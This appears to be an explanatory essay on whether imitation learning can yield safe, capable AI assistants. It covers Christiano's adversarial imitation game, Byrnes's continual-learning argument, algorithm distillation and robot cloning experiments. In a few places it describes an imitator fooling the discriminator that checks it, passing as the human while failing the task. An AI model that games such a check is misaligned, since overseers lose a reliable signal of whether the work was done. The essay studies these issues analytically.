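1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses who produced each one.
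3. Hugh changes his method to look more like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.
4. Training adjusts Arthur so that Eva is more likely to take its work for Hugh's.
5. The rounds continue until one of the players can't improve.

Nobody has to write down what counts as success, but Eva must be able to learn to recognise it. Hugh always completes the task, and Eva would notice if Arthur didn't, so if Eva can't tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur must be completing it too.

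With the blocks, Arthur might begin by dropping them, and Eva would learn to recognize Hugh by the standing pile. Arthur would then do better by stacking slowly, until Eva learned to look at the speed. If Hugh kept stacking in three seconds, Arthur would make no further progress. But Hugh can slow down to ten seconds, so that Eva can't tell the two apart and Arthur has a successful method to copy.

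Christiano says that the scheme achieves whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can achieve. Roughly, the intersection can do a task if Hugh and Arthur can each do it in a way that Eva can't distinguish from the other's. More precisely, the intersection can't do the task if Eva can learn to label every way of doing it either "Hugh" or "Arthur" so that Hugh can't use any method labelled "Arthur" and Arthur can't use any method labelled "Hugh".

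The intersection of what Hugh and Arthur can do may be less capable than either of them. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but they share no way of moving. The result also depends on which differences Eva detects. Eva may rule out methods that would have worked if it detects irrelevant differences, such as Hugh's choice of sign-off. If Eva misses important ones, Arthur can pass as Hugh while failing at the task.

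### Where the scheme comes from and what it costs

The game is adapted from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations, such as pictures, and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Arthur corresponds to the first network, Eva to the second, and Hugh to the real pictures. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also trace to these networks, already applies the idea to behaviour. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) finds the same idea in a current method for fine-tuning language models. Christiano adds a demonstrator who adapts, whereas both of these methods use fixed demonstrations.

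A second precursor is Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, from 2004. Their method finds a classifier that separates the expert from every strategy the learner has tried so far, then uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy that the classifier labels as the expert's. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, gives an example of how this can fail. In a video game, the human sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may label any player who collects a star as human. The learner then spends its time chasing stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score without them. Christiano suggests that the human inspect the classifier's rule, then keep playing without collecting stars.

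Impersonating Arthur takes a lot of work. Hugh has to understand what gives him away, so Eva needs to be transparent, explain its judgments, or provide enough feedback for Hugh to learn by trial and error. Christiano expects that Hugh will often need help from other AI systems. To save labour, Christiano suggests playing the game only occasionally once the system is in use. Arthur would normally act without interruption, but sometimes the system would pause before an action, Hugh would prepare his own version without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess which was which. Arthur's best policy is to act as if every decision might be checked.

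The imitation also becomes less faithful. Arthur ends up copying how Hugh works while Hugh is imitating Arthur, which may be slower and clumsier than Hugh's normal work and so fall short of what Cotra assumes of A[0].

In return, the game never rewards Arthur for its effects on the world, only for resembling Hugh, who is unlikely to do anything catastrophic.

### Teachers that adapt to their students

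*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this in which the teacher is a program. The teacher learns from rewards and has full information about its surroundings, while the student sees less. Training penalises the teacher for entering situations where the student can't predict its actions.

In one test, the teacher could cross a maze by a safe path through lava, but the student couldn't tell the path from the lava, so behaviour cloning and DAgger both failed. With the penalty, the teacher went around the maze, and the student copied it successfully in every test run.

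The gains were smaller on a harder task, flying a simulated drone between pillars. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 5% of flights and DAgger in 8%. The full method reached 46%, but a version without the adapting teacher reached 38% because the teacher and student networks shared a component. The teachers succeeded in more than 98% of flights, so adaptation closed only a small part of the gap between student and teacher.

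Language models show a similar pattern when they learn from stronger models. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that long chains of reasoning and much larger teachers often make worse training material for small models. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews later work in which small students learned better from short solutions and didn't always gain from the strongest teacher. A program is easy to change to suit the student, but a busy person would have to work in an unnatural way for weeks, and these experiments don't show how well people can do that.

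### How much depends on the measure of closeness

Christiano's robot fails because the comparison treats a slow stack and a quick stack as completely different. If only the final pile matters, the robot that drops 5% and stacks the rest slowly matches the person, with a total variation distance of 0, while the robot that always fails stays at 0.95. A measure could also consider how different two outcomes are, counting seven extra seconds as a small difference and a collapsed pile as a large one.

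Other standard measures don't help unless someone makes a choice of this kind. The original form of generative adversarial imitation minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693. It is lowest for always dropping, at 0.593, compared with 0.658 for the mixed policy and 0.693 for always stacking slowly. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) recommends the KL divergence from learner to demonstrator for good reason. If a demonstrator sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, minimising this divergence makes the learner pick one side, while minimising others can make it steer between the two and crash. With the blocks, however, minimising the recommended divergence makes the learner drop them.

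In an older experiment, described in *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn had chess pieces copy a queen's path, each using its own moves. The results depended heavily on how the match was measured. The king roughly followed the queen's path under one measure of distance, but reached the same points by a visibly different route under another. A rook that had to match only the final square did not follow the queen's detours.

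A designer can probably say which differences matter for blocks or chess pieces, but this is much harder for emails. "I can make Tuesday" and "I can't make Tuesday" are almost identical as text, while two polite refusals may share almost no words. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) proposes giving more weight to the aspects people care about when scoring an imitator, but warns that the imitator could act dangerously wherever it departs from the human way of doing the task.

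*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical study of learners that can't reproduce the expert's policy. It argues that such a learner has to interact with its environment to discover which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious, and that it should aim for the best policy it can carry out. The paper's method judges policies against a range of possible reward functions. If every function depends only on the pile, slow stacking scores best. If one depends only on speed, every policy available to the learner looks equally bad in the worst case. Someone still has to decide what the task is for, and imitation was attractive partly because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

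Christiano's fallback is to maximise a score, either for the outcome or for how well a rater thinks the action reproduces the intended behaviour. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation with an outcome score to train a model to repair faulty programs. A model that had learned only from human fixes made small, human-looking edits that often didn't work, while a model trained only to pass tests tended to rewrite the whole program. The combined method multiplied the test result by a second network's estimate of whether the fix was human work, so a fix that failed the tests scored zero. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed close to human size.

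A reward like this would stop the robot from dropping the blocks on purpose, but it might not teach the robot to stack slowly. A perfect Eva would see no chance that a human had made a ten-second stack, so the reward would still be zero. For the robot to learn slow stacking, either Hugh must slow down or Eva must ignore speed, as Damani and colleagues' second network ignores the model's written reasoning.

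### Variety and the size of the gap

The example also assumes that the person never stacks slowly. Suppose instead that 1% of the person's trials are slow stacks, 5% are drops and the rest are quick stacks. Minimising the KL divergence from robot to person then makes the robot produce slow stacks and drops, the two things it can do, in the same ratio as the person, so it succeeds one time in six. If 20% of the person's trials were slow stacks and 5% were still drops, it would succeed 80% of the time.

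There is reason to expect less trouble from language models. A base model has learned from millions of people, many of whom have written to an accountant for a figure, so it may already be able to use this workaround even though H never needed it. But fine-tuning on H's records alone pushes the model back towards H's habits, including those it can't perform successfully.

The size of the ability gap also matters. Suppose the robot can also attempt a three-second stack, and succeeds half the time. Attempting it every time gives a total variation distance of 0.45, so the closest copy drops half its piles even though the robot has a slow method that never fails. At a 90% success rate, the distance falls to 0.05 and the robot drops one pile in ten. The harm from imitation shrinks steadily as the robot's skill approaches the person's, and Christiano's argument loses most of its practical importance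 before the robot fully matches the person.

### When the model is better at most things

An assistant that exceeds H at many tasks can still lack a few of H's abilities, and on those tasks the argument applies as before. Where the assistant is better than H, imitation causes a different problem. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid on which the expert can move in four directions and the learner in eight. The diagonal moves are often the best ones, but they immediately distinguish the learner from the expert, so adversarial imitation penalises them. The paper's method switches off the imitation reward more often as the learner's success rate rises, leaving only the reward for reaching the goal.

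An assistant might be able to read a whole contract before answering a question about it, while H only skims. A faithful copy of H would skim too. If the assistant could answer only by reading every page, and H only by remembering a conversation with the lawyer, each could answer alone. But the intersection of their abilities would include no way to answer, because each lacks the other's method.

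Christiano hopes to recover the lost ability by giving Hugh AI assistants, which would let him work in ways no unaided person could. He is unsure how often this would succeed. The assistants would also make Hugh harder to copy, which matters for iterated amplification because its later demonstrators are whole teams.

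## Whether imitation can copy how a person learns over weeks

People learn as they work. Suppose H's client starts holding events abroad in April, and H has to learn how sales taxes work across borders. At first H forwards every foreign invoice to the accountant, but by June H is finding errors that the accountant missed. A model trained on H's records up to March has no examples of this, so to copy H faithfully it would have to become competent by itself, roughly as H did.

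Researchers call this ability *continual learning*. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. By default, a language model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model can't gain the ability to learn continually by being trained to imitate someone who has it. He accepts that machines can learn continually by other means, such as reinforcement learning.

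### A snapshot and the process behind it

The argument has four steps.

1. Imitation can capture a person at one moment. Byrnes thinks language models are already good at imitating someone as they are today, and also at imitating the same person after a month of studying an established subject.
2. The change between those two moments happens in the person's brain. It is lasting, and later changes build on earlier ones.
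3. A model's parameters, or *weights*, stay fixed after imitation training. From then on, only the *activations* vary, which are the temporary numbers the network computes while it processes its input.
4. To imitate the person's learning, the model would therefore have to reproduce in its activations what weeks of changes do to a brain. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few small updates, but not millions.

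Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a search that calls a neural network thousands of times, and it then uses the results of finished games to adjust the network. Byrnes and his critics agree that the finished program is easy to copy, since another network can learn to predict its moves. They disagree about whether imitation can also copy the way AlphaZero improves.

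Byrnes proposes a test using Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players. Train AlphaZero to 2,500, the level of a grandmaster, and stop. Give a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, records from every stage of AlphaZero's climb, and train it to imitate them. Then freeze its weights and let it continue the climb. Could it reach 3,500? Under the Elo formula, a player with that rating would expect to score

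$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-1000/400}} \approx 0.997$$

per game against the best player in the records. Byrnes is confident that the transformer would not get there. In his view, the only practical way to find out what AlphaZero would learn from the next several million games is to play them and change the network accordingly, and anyone who does that is running AlphaZero's learning method instead of imitating it.

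Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI relies on faithful imitation of people, thinks a future imitation learner could pass the test, but that it would need a chess simulator, as AlphaZero did, and would have to play about as many games.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator, one that could consider every possible computer program, would eventually settle on AlphaZero's own program, including the part that does the learning. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, limited to what a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and returns the closest match in that set. Rohatgi and colleagues call this misspecification. Christiano's robot lacked a single skill, whereas the imitator here lacks H's way of acquiring skills.

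### Textbooks for a model that has never met the subject

Byrnes's best-known illustration is a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The trained model then receives several linear algebra textbooks in its *context window*, the text it can take in at once. It is asked hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or asked to develop the subject further. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. A person with the same books would need weeks or months, but would make progress.

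His reason is *serial depth*. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the one below. It can process thousands of words at the same time within a layer, but it can't perform more steps one after another than it has layers.

Linear algebra needs many such steps. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. An ordinary language model has all these concepts in its weights and can use them from the lowest layers up. The model in the thought experiment would have to build each concept on the last within a single pass through the network, then start again for the next token because its weights would not have changed. By the third week, the human student can read sentences about matrices easily, and so is free to work on eigenvectors.

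The same limit applies to imitating a learning algorithm. When a network adjusts its weights a million times, each adjustment depends on the one before. One pass through a transformer can imitate a number of these adjustments at most proportional to its number of layers. This is true however the transformer was trained, so some readers think Byrnes has found a limit of transformers with frozen weights more than a limit of imitation. Byrnes accepts the broader claim too, since he doesn't think rewards can teach a frozen transformer to learn continually.

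### Notes and stored activations

A language model can spread its thinking over several passes by writing. Each token it writes comes out of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom, so a thousand tokens of notes give it a thousand passes in sequence. One critic suggests that the model could work out what a matrix does, write a plain explanation, and start from that explanation when it moves on to eigenvectors. Models that reason in writing already get past the limit on a single pass this way.

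Byrnes replies that such notes only make the textbook longer. The model reads them with the same weights, so if the textbook's explanation of a matrix was unintelligible to it, its own explanation probably will be too. He compares this to a student sending her notes back in time to herself before the course. They might help a little, but she would still have weeks of study ahead. He thinks the working notes of Arthur Cayley, one of the inventors of matrices, wouldn't be enough for the model either.

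Byrnes and his critic disagree about whether any text could let a network with fixed weights grasp a deep new subject fast enough to write a useful next word. Byrnes thinks no such text exists. His critic finds it plausible that one would exist for some model in the near future, though perhaps slightly less plausible than at the start of the exchange. Neither has a proof. It does count against notes that they leave out most of what the model works out in each pass. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, whereas the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers.

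However, a transformer carries over not only text but also some of its intermediate results for every earlier token, which it can use when processing later ones. The critic argues that a change in these stored results can have the same effect on the next token as a change in the weights. For example, after a long explanation of matrices, the results stored at the final full stop might contain a rich summary that the model can use for every later token.

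The store is organised by layer, which limits what the network can use. The fourth layer has access only to what the network had computed about earlier tokens by the time it reached the fourth layer. The most developed results come from the top layers, so a new token can use them only near the end of its own processing. The critic agrees that transformers work this way and that current models are bad at forming such summaries. He also isn't sure that they would ever learn to form them from text prediction.

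A different design could remove the obstacle by giving the bottom layer the top layer's results for the previous token. The weights could then hold a rule for learning, and the activations could hold whatever the model had learned so far. Recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from each step to the next, work somewhat like this. One of Byrnes's readers trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, and it went on learning successfully up to step 100, past the length of the demonstrations. But the network only had to keep track of how often each machine paid out. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a state of a billion numbers could in principle mimic a billion changing weights, but he doubts that training would ever produce such a network or that anyone could afford to run it.

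The critic has more hope for notes if the model is trained with reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for completing long projects would favor good note-taking. The model might write several explanations of the same idea, choose analogies that suit its own lower layers, and go back to another passage when it detected that it hadn't understood the first. This may well be right, but the ability would then come from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The rewards would train the model to learn in whatever way suits a transformer, and nothing in the training would make that resemble how H learns.

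### Changing the weights after training

Wyeth agrees with Byrnes that a long context and fixed weights are probably not enough. He leans weakly towards thinking that modest additions would be enough, either fine-tuning the model from time to time or training it on the results of its own reasoning. Another reader describes a cycle in which a model works for a few months with a very long context, and then its developer adds the successful results to the next training run.

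In practice, someone has to turn months of messy work into good training examples, and the new training must not damage the model's existing abilities. But Byrnes mainly asks what the new training rewards or copies.

If the developer fine-tunes the assistant every month on H's latest records, the training is still imitation, but H has to learn about foreign sales taxes first, and the assistant is always a month behind. If the assistant instead handles the invoices itself and trains on the attempts that turned out well, it can learn something H never knew, but it is then learning from its own successes rather than from H. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program that begins by imitating players who are all very nice to the ghosts. If it then trains to increase its score, it will soon stop being nice to them.

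An even more direct reply to the AlphaZero comparison is that a language model could write out AlphaZero's kind of search as text. A Go board has 361 points, so writing out a board with an estimated value for each point takes several hundred tokens, and a context window of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 boards. That is enough for the 196 positions reached by the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best answers to each. The model would revise its estimates after looking ahead, and further training would adjust its weights to predict the revised estimates. Here too, the weights change, and the targets come from the model's own search, so the model is no longer copying anyone. Byrnes has no particular objection to this.

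Wyeth wants to train by imitation alone. The model would learn to imitate people over periods long enough that predicting them requires predicting how they learn. Once trained, it would update itself as it worked, either by changing its weights according to a rule learned in training or through activations rich enough to have the same effect. Byrnes restates the idea as writing down a large family of learning algorithms and using imitation to select the one that behaves most like H.

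Byrnes accepts that this is possible in principle. But he says that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms have covered spaces of only about 100 bits, or 100 yes-or-no choices, and the source code of a learning algorithm contains far more information. The family would also have to include something close to what H's brain does, and Byrnes thinks that ensuring this would take reverse-engineering the brain. Among the proposals to keep changing the weights, only Wyeth's has the model go beyond H's latest records without a teacher other than H. It is also the furthest of them from anything engineers have built.

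A model's weights can be updated quickly. In February 2026 the AI company Sakana released Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that modifies a large model. Making an adapter normally takes many steps of fine-tuning, but Sakana trained a second network to generate one directly from a document. An assistant with this tool could learn the client's new travel policy in the morning and would not need to reread it in the afternoon.

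The reader who cited Doc-to-LoRA as an objection to Byrnes conceded that it isn't imitation learning as such. Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual learning, by which he means learning like AlphaZero's, where new skills keep building on earlier ones. Another reader asked whether a network of this kind could learn from how the weights of 10,000 learning programs change, then repeatedly produce such changes itself. That would be imitating learning directly. It might work for programs, because anyone can save their weights at every step, but no recording software can save the changes in H's brain.

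### Training on records of learning

One experiment did train a model to imitate learners. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran reinforcement learning programs on thousands of small tasks and saved everything they did, from their first clumsy attempts to their last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The objective is behaviour cloning with a longer memory:

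$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \,\big|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $o_t$ is the learner's current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is its history of observations, actions and rewards so far. If that history covers several attempts, a model must predict how the learner improves between attempts to predict the next action well.

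In one task, a player starts in the middle of a dark room of 9 by 9 squares and has to find an invisible goal within 20 steps. The goal stays in the same place across attempts. With its weights frozen, the transformer wandered at first, then found the goal and did better on later attempts. It also learned in a larger room, in a maze it saw through a simulated camera, and in a game with a hidden key and a hidden door. That game has 6,561 versions, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training.

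A second transformer trained only on records of fully trained experts failed to learn in most of these settings. The experts already knew where the goal was, so their records contained no examples of searching. An employer who wants a copy of H should therefore keep the records from H's first weeks in the job, including the mistakes, as well as those from H's best year.

The transformer learned faster than the programs it imitated, although the programs performed slightly better in the end. In one test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt in each history, so the records showed improvement in bigger jumps, and the transformer learned to improve in bigger jumps too.

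It is unclear how much of this is learning, because the 81 versions of the dark room differ only in the position of the goal. Soon after publication, a sceptical researcher pointed out that a very short rule is enough: if an earlier attempt ended in a reward, go back to that spot, and otherwise wander. Laskin and colleagues also tested the transformer on slot machines whose pattern was the reverse of the one in training, and it did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied. But a short rule is enough here too, since trying the machines and staying with one that pays works under either pattern.

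Byrnes also objects that the source programs trained until they had mastered their tasks, so the transformer saw expert play in training, even if not for the exact goal it later faced. He compares it to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game's final opponent and then beats it in two. That person has learned how to beat the opponent rather than how to learn. A better experiment would cut off the training histories well before the source programs reach their best performance and check whether the transformer keeps improving beyond anything it saw.

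Byrnes looked for such a result in later papers and found none. In the learning curves he checked from a 2025 follow-up, the imitator never does better than the play in its context window. Another successor, OmniRL, trained on randomly generated tasks and then adapted to unfamiliar benchmark games, which answers part of the complaint about near-identical tasks. But it did not outperform good programs trained for a single game, and it works only where the observations and actions are discrete. These experiments show that imitation can teach a model to search and adjust within a familiar kind of problem, but not that the model can take a skill further than its demonstrators did.

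### Language models with an early cut-off

Nobody has built the model in Byrnes's example, one trained without linear algebra. The closest are language models trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It can't be used to test Byrnes's example, because matrices predate 1931, but its training data should contain nothing about programming a digital computer.

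The researchers showed models of this kind a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 tries per problem. The models solved some problems, but far fewer than models with the same architecture that had trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that decodes it by changing one plus sign to a minus.

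Levine and colleagues suggest that this success indicates an understanding of inverse functions, and they found that performance improved slowly but steadily with model size. For now the result fits Byrnes's prediction, but it is a weak test. The models got a handful of examples, with no textbook and no room for long notes. They were also trained on little text by current standards, with 260 billion tokens for talkie against the more than 10 trillion that OpenAI's public training summary gives for GPT-6 Astra. Some later information had also leaked into talkie's training data, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and this may have contributed to even its few successes.

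Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back further in *A Language Model from 1913*, training a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens. They tested its language understanding and whether it keeps to its cut-off date, using 2,344 historical events. A natural next step would be to give such a model a modern textbook. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, so a fairer version of the thought experiment is feasible.

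### New theorems and new concepts

Byrnes also claims more broadly that language models are good at using concepts from their training text and bad at inventing new ones. He cites the billions of dollars AI companies spend each year on training data, and the trouble models have with large private programs whose peculiarities appear nowhere on the internet. He adds that mathematicians seemed to agree at the time that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

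Retraction Watch (October 2026), in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. The rest show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read, which Byrnes already accepts. He allows that a model can combine known ideas in ways nobody has tried, and a problem that mathematicians have already stated can often be solved with concepts they already have. The manuscripts bear on his claim only where a proof depends on a new idea, such as an object that the model defined and then reasoned about for many pages. Even one clear case would be strong evidence against him. Without one, the manuscripts still make his limit look less important, because they show that a model can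 make progress on many problems by recombining known concepts.

The manuscripts can't rescue imitation in any case, because OpenAI also trains its models with rewards.

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, makes a distinction similar to Byrnes's. It separates three kinds of reasoning: deducing consequences from premises, generalising from many cases, and *abduction*, which means coming up with a new explanation for a surprising fact. Its example of abduction is Einstein, who found new axioms by imagining physical situations for which no text existed. On this view, models that deduce well but can't do abduction would be expected to produce many new proofs. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because finding a long proof also takes a lot of guessing about what might be true.

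*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes to settle such questions by experiment. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough, and an AI system would receive all the knowledge available before it and nothing from afterwards. The system may train on this material, so a pass would show that machines can make such a breakthrough, but not that they can do it with fixed weights. To test Byrnes's claim, the organisers could train the system on everything up to, say, twenty years before the breakthrough and supply the rest only as text to read.

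### How much learning the job takes

H spent two months in the spring learning the rules on cross-border sales tax. A base model doesn't need to do that, because people have already written about the subject and the model has trained on more of that text than H will ever read. Byrnes makes a similar point about programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Most people have to learn something to do them, but someone who had read two billion lines of code wouldn't. Reading that much would take about a century, day and night.

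Much of what remains is information that notes can hold, such as which colleagues never answer email or where the client likes to stay in Lisbon. Byrnes's argument is about new ways of understanding things, not this kind of information, and an assistant needs new ways of understanding less often than a scientist does. The most likely source of trouble in an office is something private and intricate, such as a booking system that one employee has patched for fifteen years and never documented.

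The assistant in Cotra's example could succeed at nearly as many tasks without learning the way H does, but it would be a less faithful imitation of H. A model that handles foreign invoices correctly on the first of April is not doing what H would have done, and if it gets stuck in the old booking system, it will not work its way out as H would. Training on records of H would do little to fix this, even with a better kind of network, because the records contain too few examples of H learning something new. Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 complete histories of learning to teach a transformer to find a square in a dark room, while someone in H's job might master three or four new things in a year.

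## Experiments with robots, games and computer control

Researchers can have a simulated robot repeat the same block-stacking task as often as they like, changing one thing at a time, but they can't rerun a person's day that way. Many robots also learn their movements from demonstrations alone, without rewards, so their results reflect only imitation.

Human demonstrations are slow to collect, and people can't change one habit at a time on request. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), Park and Levine replaced people with programs that move a simulated robot arm much as people do. Each program picks random points for the stages of a job, such as grasping, lifting and carrying, and joins them with a smooth curve. It varies the speed, grip and strategy between runs, and occasionally makes a mistake and recovers. Within a run it follows a plan, so each movement depends on what came before.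 Programs written for earlier tests tended to push the controls to their limits or add random jitter, and models trained on them didn't reliably show the problems that engineers encounter with human data. The new programs produce up to 200,000 steps a second, so a model can train on an unlimited supply of new demonstrations.

### When more demonstrations don't help

Some policies failed almost completely even with this unlimited supply. They chose a single action from the current state of the arm and the objects, 50 times a second. Policies that used action chunking, which means choosing and carrying out 25 actions (half a second of movement) at a time, did far better on the same tasks.

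The number of choices a policy makes can't fully explain the failure. A policy that chooses 50 times a second has many more chances to make errors, which can accumulate, than one that chooses twice a second. To test whether this was the cause, Park and Levine trained a policy that still chose every action separately, but based each choice on the state from up to nine steps earlier. It had as many chances to make errors as the policy that failed, yet it performed well, though not as well as the policy with chunks.

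The demonstrator's plan also matters. An arm halfway across the table may be about to grip a block from the left or from the right, and a snapshot doesn't show which. A policy that works from snapshots can switch sides at every step. Park and Levine tested this by making the demonstrator replan at every step, so there was no lasting plan to miss. The gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but did not close, so both causes probably contribute.

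The natural remedy is to show the policy the last half-second as well as the present. This made its predictions of the demonstrator's actions more accurate, but it could make the robot less successful. The policy may have learned the "copycat" habit of repeating its previous action, or a larger input may give it more ways to end up in unfamiliar situations. Park and Levine do not determine which explanation is right, but they rule out a shortage of data as the cause.

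Accuracy on records was a poor guide in other ways too. Engineers often stop training when a model begins to *overfit*, that is, to keep improving on the records it trains on while getting worse on records it hasn't seen. Here the robots generally kept improving after that point, and ended up much more successful than when overfitting began. On one task, models trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly better than models trained on 50,000 from the same program. On another, models trained on 10,000 did better than models trained on 30,000.

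Other researchers had reported such reversals in self-driving and robotics, and suspected that their larger datasets differed in content from the smaller ones. That can't be the reason here, because all the demonstrations were random samples from the same source. Networks four times as large showed the same reversal, so limited capacity doesn't explain it either. A different measure of prediction error followed success more closely, but did not fully account for the reversal. Park and Levine's remaining suggestion, for which they have only indirect evidence, is that an overfitted model stays close to the most similar demonstration it has seen. It would then follow a path that has already led to success, which would keep it out of situations that no demonstrator met.

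In another test, they multiplied the position coordinates in the model's input by 10 or by 0.1, which removes no information. The models' scores on the records were almost identical, but their success rates differed widely. Each model's departure from the demonstrator, measured in situations the model itself had reached, predicted success better than those scores did.

Copying human-like behaviour also took a surprisingly large network. About half a million parameters is typical for earlier scripted demonstrations. With the new demonstrations, performance kept improving up to about half a billion parameters, even though the tasks were basic and the model received exact positions instead of camera images. The method used to generate movements was part of the cause, but larger networks still did better when Park and Levine switched to another method. Matching what a demonstrator does, the third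 requirement for Cotra's A[0], can take a large network even for one arm and a few blocks.

### Hiding the answer from the demonstrator

Changing the demonstrator can help more than adding data. Zisselman and colleagues tested this idea with people who steered a robot arm to push a peg into a matching hole while watching through two cameras on the arm. In some sessions, software hid the hole's shape on their screens, so these "blindfolded" demonstrators had to explore. The recordings kept the full picture, so the model always trained on complete images.

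The results below are for models trained on square and star-shaped pegs.

| Peg | Success when demonstrators saw the hole | Success when the hole was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 71% | 96% |
| Star | 67% | 96% |
| Plus, absent from training | 20% | 100% |
| Ellipse, absent from training | 17% | 96% |

A person who can see the hole turns the peg to the right angle and pushes it in, which requires a different movement for each shape, but someone who can't see it feels around until the peg slides in, which works for almost any shape. Copying this search also makes the clone less sensitive to changes in lighting or small control errors, which may be why it inserted even the familiar pegs more often.

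The paper supports this with a bound on how far the clone falls short of the best policy for each task. One term in the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of different tasks demonstrated and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator's decisions draw on information about the particular task. A blindfold that cuts $I$ to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrator perform worse.

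The extra exploration makes demonstrations longer. In a maze game, people needed about 29 moves when they could see the whole maze and 52 when they saw only their immediate surroundings. To check whether the clone did better only because it had more recorded moves, Zisselman and colleagues trained another model on the same total number of moves from players who saw the whole maze, but it still did badly on new mazes.

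Hiding too much from the demonstrators can also hurt performance. When the researchers covered the demonstrators' camera images with random noise instead of hiding the hole, moderate noise gave 96% success on the plus-shaped peg. With heavy noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the clone inserted the peg in 21% of attempts.

As when Hugh slows down for Arthur, the clone becomes more capable by copying a person who works under a handicap.

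### What practice adds

None of these demonstrators could show the robot how to handle mistakes that only the robot makes. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) let a robot practise after it had learned from demonstrations. Their *vision-language-action model*, built at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its initial training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots.

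Practice works as follows.

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many more steps the robot will need.
3. The training program uses these predictions to label each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it brought the robot closer to success than expected.
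4. The model trains on all the actions together with their labels. In use, it always receives the label "positive", so it favours the kind of action that helped.

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 400 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts another 330. Each step costs one point, so the *advantage* of those 50 steps is

$$A = -50 + (-330) - (-400) = 20$$

The robot got 70 steps closer to completing the task while taking 50 steps, a gain of 20. If that gain is above the threshold for the task, the label is positive. An operator's corrections always get a positive label.

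Step 4 is still behaviour cloning in form, but Amin and colleagues classify the method as reinforcement learning because many of the actions are now the robot's own and the labels depend on how its attempts turned out.

Amin and colleagues compared the practised model with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. The starting model had never learned from its own attempts, but it was not a pure imitator, because its initial training had already attached labels to people's actions. Practice more than doubled successful jobs per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The practised model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except the varied laundry, which they measured on button-up shirts.

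Imitation had already brought success on T-shirts and shorts close to the maximum, but two rounds of practice without human corrections still raised the number of finished items per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data. Output fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second. Each of these rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could step in.

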